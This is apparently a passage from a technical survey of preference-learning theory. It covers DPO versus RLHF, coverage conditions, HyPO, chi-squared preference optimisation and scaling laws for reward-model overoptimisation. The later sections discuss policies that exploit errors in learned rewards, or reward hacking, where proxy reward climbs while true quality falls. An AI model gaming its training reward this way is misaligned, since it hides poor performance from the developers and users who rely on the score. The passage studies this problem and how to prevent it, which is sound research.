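Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution of RLHF's second stage. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

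where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry model. DPO therefore gives any policy $\pi$ an implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

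and searches for the policy with the smallest average value of $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y^+) - \hat r_\pi(x,y^-)\big)$ over the recorded comparisons. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of $\hat r$. Training never samples from the new policy.

With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of one response relative to another changes the difference in implicit reward by only 0.07. A difference of one unit, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, requires changing the relative probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small errors in the implicit reward can therefore correspond to large errors in the policy.

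### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of one half each and never produces $y_3$. The true reward is 0 for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and $-1$ for $y_3$, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy whose implicit reward is $-0.1$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$ has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses. Solving $0.1\log(\pi(y)/0.5) = -0.1$ gives each of these responses a probability of $0.5\,e^{-1} \approx 0.184$, so the remaining 63% goes to $y_3$.

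The expected true reward falls from 0 to $-0.63$, and the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is infinite. Song and colleagues use this construction to prove that, without all-policy coverage, a small average error in the implicit reward does not guarantee any level of performance on the objective DPO is meant to maximise.

More comparisons would not help, because people choose between $y_1$ and $y_2$ at random and the policy correctly predicts this, so it already minimises the DPO loss exactly. So does every other policy that gives the two responses equal probability, including one that returns $y_3$ 99.9% of the time. RLHF avoids this problem because it computes the KL penalty on the new policy's own responses. Any probability on $y_3$ makes the penalty infinite, and no finite learned reward can compensate for that.

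Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that DPO may never return such a policy. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is already at a minimum of the loss and training that starts there would stay there. But a simulation by Song and colleagues suggests that DPO can drift towards such a policy. They used 500 responses with unrelated rewards and 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. As training went on, DPO raised the average probability of the other 250 responses, about which the comparisons gave no information.

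### The two guarantees

Both guarantees concern the true reward minus the KL penalty,

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned or implicit reward on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For DPO, the bound is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O(C_{\text{all}}\,\varepsilon),$$

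where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest density ratio that any policy in the class can reach on any response. If the class contains every policy, $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least the number of possible responses. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{470}$.

For RLHF, suppose that the learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$ on every response. The trained policy scores at least as well on the training objective as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which pays no penalty. Hence

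$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \le 2R', \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy stays within 20 nats of the reference. The best policy does too if the true reward lies in the same range. The data therefore need to cover only the policies in this KL ball, and the bound becomes

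$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O(C_{\text{KL}}\,\varepsilon),$$

where $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest density ratio within the ball. In the example with three responses, $C_{\text{all}}$ is infinite, but $C_{\text{KL}}$ is at most 2, because no policy in the ball ever returns $y_3$.

Both bounds contain $C$ rather than $\sqrt C$ because the proof changes the distribution of two responses at once. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to one response at a time would give $\sqrt C$ for both methods and preserve the separation between them.

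### Does clipping make the RLHF bound realistic?

Song and colleagues justify the limit $R'$ on the grounds that practitioners commonly clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no corresponding step, because its implicit reward is the logarithm of a density ratio, which has no natural limit.

The defence works for clipping, which enforces the bound by construction. It is weaker for normalisation, because dividing the rewards by their standard deviation on a sample doesn't stop the model from giving a score of 50 to a response outside that sample.

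Clipping can also change the result greatly. In the table of five responses in the first section, $y_4$ has a probability of 0.0001 and a learned reward of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would return it almost every time. If the developer clips the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, $y_4$ ties with the best response for reward, and RLHF returns it with a probability of about 0.00017.

This protection depends on a common response having the top score. If the best common response scored 0.5 and a rare bad one scored 1, RLHF would multiply the probability of the bad one relative to the common one by about 150 with $\beta = 0.1$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$ with $\beta = 0.01$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for $\beta$.

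Song and colleagues also warn that $C_{\text{KL}}$ can be exponentially large. Suppose the rarest response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its total probability is $10^{-100}$. A policy that always returns it has a density ratio of $10^{100}$. A policy within 20 nats of the reference can still return it about 9% of the time, with a ratio of about $10^{99}$, so restricting policies to the KL ball reduces the coefficient by a factor of only 11. The infinite gap in the three-response example is an idealisation, because language models give every response some probability unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens.

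A bounded reward gives a tighter bound when applied directly to the exact RLHF solution. The solution's density ratio is $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, which is at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or about $5 \times 10^8$ with the same numbers. This is far below $10^{99}$, but a policy that training has only partly optimised may exceed this bound. A chi-squared penalty can reduce the requirement to single-policy coverage, but Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty cannot.

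### HyPO

The separation suggests a way to repair DPO. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on recorded comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy in training, which need no labels. If the resulting policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ of the reference, it has the same form of guarantee as RLHF.

In 2024, Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, using small Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

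| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the KL divergence in both models. Its advantage in win rate is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, and they suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

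They also fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. HyPO also penalised long answers in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole gain. One pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO.

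The worst-case bound is far from useful for any of the summarisation models. The average coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so even the lowest divergence in the table, 27.1 nats, gives a coefficient of more than $5 \times 10^{11}$. The reward error would have to be below about one in a million to keep $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ below 1. The experiments support the prediction that penalising the policy's own samples keeps it closer to the reference, but coverage cannot explain why the summaries were good.

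### Coverage through shared features

Density ratios treat every response as unrelated to every other. A model with shared features can learn about a response that never occurs in the data, as in the linear example with three responses in the first section. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use a measure of uncertainty that takes this into account. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the features of a response, and let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$. For a new difference $z$, the uncertainty is

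$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. In the linear example, the feature vectors are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. After 10,000 comparisons of the first two responses, the uncertainty about the difference between them is 0.01. The uncertainty about the difference between the first and the third is only 0.02, although the third has an infinite density ratio.

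Song and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with 100 responses described by 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average. Developers had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This effect can be desirable when the features generalise correctly, as in this experiment, but it can also go wrong, as in the simulation with 500 unrelated responses.

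A learner can also use $u$ to be pessimistic. Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple $b$ of the uncertainty from the learned reward before optimising it, with the average features of a reference policy as the point of comparison. With high probability, the result satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le 2b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$ in the class, where $u(x,y)$ is the uncertainty about the difference between the response's features and that average. The learned policy's own coverage no longer appears. But the subtraction has to outweigh the error on every response, which is a uniform condition on the error bars. They can be wide where data are scarce, so this is easier to satisfy than uniform accuracy, but it still relies on a true reward that is linear in known features.

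*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a greedy policy that doesn't use pessimism. The policy's main advantage is that it needs less computation, because pessimistic methods have to solve an often demanding optimisation problem at every step.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (January 2026) study how well a policy trained on $n$ prompts performs on new prompts from the same source. They assume that the learner can observe the true reward, which is linear in the features. Their coverage condition requires that, for every possible prompt and response, the part of the feature vector outside the directions in feature space that the training prompts reach has length at most of order $1/n$. The regret is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, with no separate factor for the number of features.

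The condition allows many directions to be missing from the data if no response uses them much. But it is uniform over all prompts and responses, and the constant in the bound grows if the training data cover some directions only weakly. The result leaves out errors in a learned reward, so it concerns a different source of regret from the theorems of Song and colleagues. For ordinary gradient ascent, Li and colleagues prove a rate of order $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps with $n$ prompts. With 10,000 prompts, it would take on the order of 100 million steps for the first term to become as small as the second.

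### Models that cannot represent the truth

Even all-policy coverage does not guarantee that DPO will improve the policy. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, so no policy has a density ratio above 3. The policy class has a single parameter $\theta$, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the class cannot raise the probabilities of both the first and second responses relative to that of the third.

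Suppose people mostly compare the first response with the third. They tend to prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data, the outcome depends on which pairs people compare:

| Comparisons in the data | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, before training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
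| Only first against third | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Only first against second | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |

If the pairs were drawn from the reference policy, they would be equally common, and DPO would improve the reward. The failure therefore requires both a restricted policy class and an unbalanced dataset. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, because the theorem assumes a small average error in the implicit reward, and the smallest root-mean-square error this class can achieve under the reference policy is about 0.7. Even with this restricted class, RLHF with an accurate reward model could not end up with a lower reward than the reference policy.

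Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to the implicit rewards of the training responses so that the policy alone no longer has to fit every preference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

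Which method benefits from a restricted model depends on which model is restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
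| **Policy class does not** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In InstructGPT, the largest policy had 175 billion parameters and the reward model had 6 billion, so the reward class could realistically be too small. But a rule for judging responses may be simpler than a policy for writing them. Shi and colleagues also show that collecting new comparisons during training is not always enough for DPO to succeed when the policy class is too small.

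With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$ after $n$ comparisons, because training the policy directly hides the fact that few features matter. A reward model that searches for a small set of relevant features has error of order $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, $d/n$ is 0.1 and $k\log d/n$ is about 0.001. The search is computationally hard in general. For a more practical penalty on the weights, the bound is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.03 in this example.

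### Collecting new comparisons

RLHF's fresh samples limit the KL divergence, but the reward model that scores them is still trained on the old comparisons. If people also label new responses during training, those labels can correct the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards. Xiong and colleagues note that some developers were already collecting new comparisons about once a week.

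They propose choosing those comparisons with two policies. The main policy is the best one according to the current reward estimate. The second, called the enhancer, differs from it in the directions where $u$ is largest, within a limit on the KL divergence between them. People then compare a response from each. This works for linear rewards because the uncertainty of the next comparison can be large only a limited number of times. With 100 features, $\lambda = 1$ and feature differences of length at most 1, it can exceed 1 at most about 390 times, however many responses exist. If the existing data already cover the best policy well, the enhancer can simply be the reference policy.

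Kim and colleagues regard many exploration methods of this kind as impractical and ask what happens without them. In the version of DPO they study, each round samples pairs from the current policy, has an annotator label them and fits a new policy to the labels. They describe an effect called coverage improvement, in which each batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative.

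Their theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and policies that depend linearly on features through a softmax. Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the variance of the features, which is never larger than the largest density ratio. To estimate the target policy's parameters to within $\epsilon$, a learner that samples only from the initial policy needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

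$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ is the size of the parameter region that the learner searches, leaving aside factors for the number of features and further logarithms. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about a million comparisons instead of 100 million. The coefficient no longer multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$, but it has not disappeared. A learner that discovers good responses only by sampling from its initial policy still needs about $C$ samples to get started.

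Kim and colleagues can remove this dependence by drawing half of the data from a fixed distribution designed in advance so that the comparisons cover all directions in feature space. Two rounds are then enough. But the design requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for a language model.

They also tested on-policy DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human annotators. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Training on a fixed dataset for three passes gave 41.3%. On TL;DR, a 1.4-billion-parameter model kept improving over five rounds, whereas DPO on the first round's data began to get worse after one pass. Since a reward model supplied the labels, these experiments show how quickly a policy can learn the annotator's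 preferences. More rounds of comparisons would not correct the annotator's mistakes on new responses.

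## Does a penalty for leaving the reference model make average accuracy enough?

RLHF penalises the KL divergence from the reference model because a learned reward is accurate, on average, only for responses like those the reference model produces. Average accuracy would be enough if the penalty kept the policy among such responses, but a policy can make a rare response far more common while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. The KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that average accuracy is enough unless the errors in the reward have light tails. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence can turn average accuracy into a guarantee, under several further assumptions.

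### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization means that true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed the curve

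$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their peak came later and was higher.

In these experiments the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher learned reward than policies trained without one, but the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

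DPO has no separate reward model but shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. One of the related methods, IPO, showed little or no decline in the largest model.

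Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO policy's implicit reward classified preferences and how good its summaries were. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar finding for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models do better than others on validation tests, but often do worse once a policy is optimised against them.

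More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. (For the smallest model, $\log M$ fits almost equally well.) They derive this rate from a model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference can then gain at most

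$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit involving $K$ comes from applying the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to the true reward. The limit involving $M$ holds because the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared, and the largest of $m$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about 6 more nats.

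Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this limit by using a learned reward that equals the expected true reward given the data. Such a reward cannot be too high on average for any policy, so optimising it causes no overoptimisation. Ordinary training, however, does not guarantee such a reward model. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, so they did not test what happens when training moves the policy further away.

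A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in GRPO software, the total KL divergence from the reference model over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats.

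### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$.

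To construct such a policy, choose a threshold $t$ and let $q(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above it. The new policy raises this probability to $c/t$ for some constant $c$, and leaves the proportions among the high-scoring responses unchanged. Those responses contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the expected learned reward. The KL divergence is at most about

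$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,q(t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this penalty approaches zero as $t$ increases. The table uses $q(t) = 1/t^3$ and $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding it, reference policy | Probability, new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.020 |
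| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

Each of these policies raises the expected learned reward by about 15, and a larger $c$ would raise it further. With such a reward, the RLHF objective has no maximum for any $\beta$, so a stronger penalty does not solve the problem.

If the true reward has light tails, it gains nothing in the limit, because the Donsker-Varadhan inequality bounds its increase and the bound goes to zero with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

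The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too. Some developers instead adjust $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near a target. If the errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues expect this to keep the true reward near the reference policy's level, but their argument is informal.

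### Light-tailed, independent errors

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, optimisation keeps helping. The exact RLHF solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent under the reference policy, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The policy therefore earns the same true reward as it would with a perfect learned reward, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. If the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. An optimal policy exists only if the tails are light enough for the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ to be finite.

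The weakness also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for an optimiser that samples from the reference policy and keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are independent and light-tailed.

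Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker versions of it may not be enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The learned reward adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and has light tails. But nearly all of the highest learned rewards go to responses with mediocre true reward and a large positive error, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true reward of 6. Selecting more strictly for learned reward therefore can't raise the average true reward much above 1.

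Dependence of this kind may explain the results of Gao and colleagues. They point out that if the error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the learned reward, but in their experiments it eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also have features that people dislike. They also mention two other possible explanations, that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in public models too.

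### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. These texts resemble what a reference policy would produce.

The Pythia rewards on random strings and the Starling rewards on the Llama texts were both close to normally distributed. The Starling rewards on random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail but a standard estimator of tail weight was also consistent with a light one.

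They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03, so these sequences are nothing like the exploits in the theorem, which raise average reward a lot with little KL divergence.

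This is evidence against heavy tails within the range they could test. But a sample of 16,000 texts can easily miss a kind of response that occurs less than once in 5,000, and the theorem concerns responses far rarer than that. The measurements also describe the learned reward rather than its error. A light-tailed learned reward suggests a light-tailed error, since heavy tails in the error would otherwise have to be cancelled by heavy tails in the true reward.

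No reward over a finite set of texts is strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values. Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, but they warn that it can introduce another error. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares, clipping it removes any incentive to care about the largest gains and losses.

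### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues change the penalty instead. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Let $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the density ratio. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a reward $r$ under the mixed penalty, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(w + \log w) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

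Under the KL penalty alone, the corresponding formula is $\beta\log w$ plus a constant. The new method therefore modifies DPO by replacing $\log w$ with $w + \log w$ in the implicit reward, and it also limits the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the formula would then fail.

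The extra $w$ limits how large the density ratio can get. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The average of $w$ under the reference policy is 1, so at least one response has $w \le 1$, and its $w + \log w$ is at most 1. The value of $w + \log w$ can differ by at most $1/\beta = 10$ between responses, so the largest ratio satisfies $w + \log w \le 11$ and is therefore below 11. Under the KL penalty alone, $\log w$ can differ by 10, so the ratio can reach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

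Suppose the reference model produces a bad response once in a million times, and that response has a learned reward of 1 while all others have 0. The KL-penalised policy produces it about 2% of the time. The policy with the mixed penalty produces it fewer than 11 times in a million.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. A safe response has a probability of one half under the reference policy and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. The fourth response is common and has a true reward of 0. The data may well contain neither rare response. If so, the learner can't tell which of the two is good and may choose a reward function that swaps their rewards.

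With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO returns the bad rare response 69% of the time, and its regret against the safe response is 0.34. The best choice of $\beta$ reduces the regret only to about 0.01, because a weaker penalty makes the bad response more likely and a stronger one leaves too much probability on the worthless common response. With the mixed penalty, the regret is about 0.0004 at $\beta = 0.05$. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no choice of $\beta$ makes DPO perform well.

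### Why the penalty amounts to pessimism

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of a policy's reward by at least as much as the reward might be overestimated. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds this overestimate by $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$, where $C^\pi$ is the policy's average coverage and $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the data. A chi-squared penalty subtracts a multiple of $C^\pi$, which grows faster than $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$ as coverage gets worse.

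The argument is simplest for a learner that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta C^\pi$. Its policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well on this objective as any comparison policy $\pi^*$, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon + \beta\,C^{\pi^*} + \Big(\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon - \beta\,C^{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The term in brackets is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for any policy the learner picks, so the bound no longer depends on the learned policy's own coverage. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}})$ gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon$. If the comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of 100 and the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.02.

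A KL penalty doesn't allow this cancellation. In the earlier example of a response with probability $10^{-12}$ and an error of 1,000, the policy had a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, and its reward was overestimated by 45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is about 0.1, while $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$ is about 200 million.

Xiong and colleagues also achieve pessimism, but they need error bars that are wide enough on every response. The chi-squared penalty replaces these with a density ratio, which a developer can compute for any response, and needs the reward to be accurate only on average. Huang and colleagues show that the policy from their DPO-like method maximises its own implicit reward minus the mixed penalty, so a similar argument applies. Their main theorem states that, with a suitable $\beta$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

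$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward (the smallest is 0), $V_{\max}$ is the largest difference in implicit reward between two responses to a prompt, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The bound requires only single-policy coverage. In contrast, Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs all-policy coverage, even when the data cover the comparison policy well.

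Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are average win rates over three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
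| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the two methods perform about equally well. The chi-squared method holds up much better with a weaker penalty or longer training, but its win rate also falls after four passes at $\beta = 0.05$. Since the same $\beta$ constrains the policy more tightly under the mixed penalty, the comparison is better evidence of robustness to a poor choice of $\beta$ than of the best achievable result.

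### The remaining assumptions

The policy class must contain the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. The bound $V_{\max}$ must also hold for every policy in the class and every pair of responses. This condition is still uniform, but it limits the size of the implicit reward rather than its error, and a developer can measure that size and control it by clipping. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is unknown, but Huang and colleagues can still guarantee a regret bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root without knowing it.

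The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ can increase the number of comparisons needed far more. It is about 7 for a maximum reward of 1, but about 22,000 for a maximum of 5. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so a maximum of 5 multiplies it by about 500 million. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses differ in reward by 5, the worse one wins less than 1% of the time, so a comparison reveals little about the exact size of the gap. Huang and colleagues describe the exponential factor as intrinsic to this model and note that all earlier work has it too.

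The guarantee also requires preferences to follow from a reward. If preferences can be circular, there may be no best response, so a common goal is to find the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. They construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner with a density ratio of at most 2. They measure error by how far a policy is from being a minimax winner, and show that any learner has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however many comparisons it sees. Learning can fail in this way because a policy's strongest opponent may use responses that the data do not contain.

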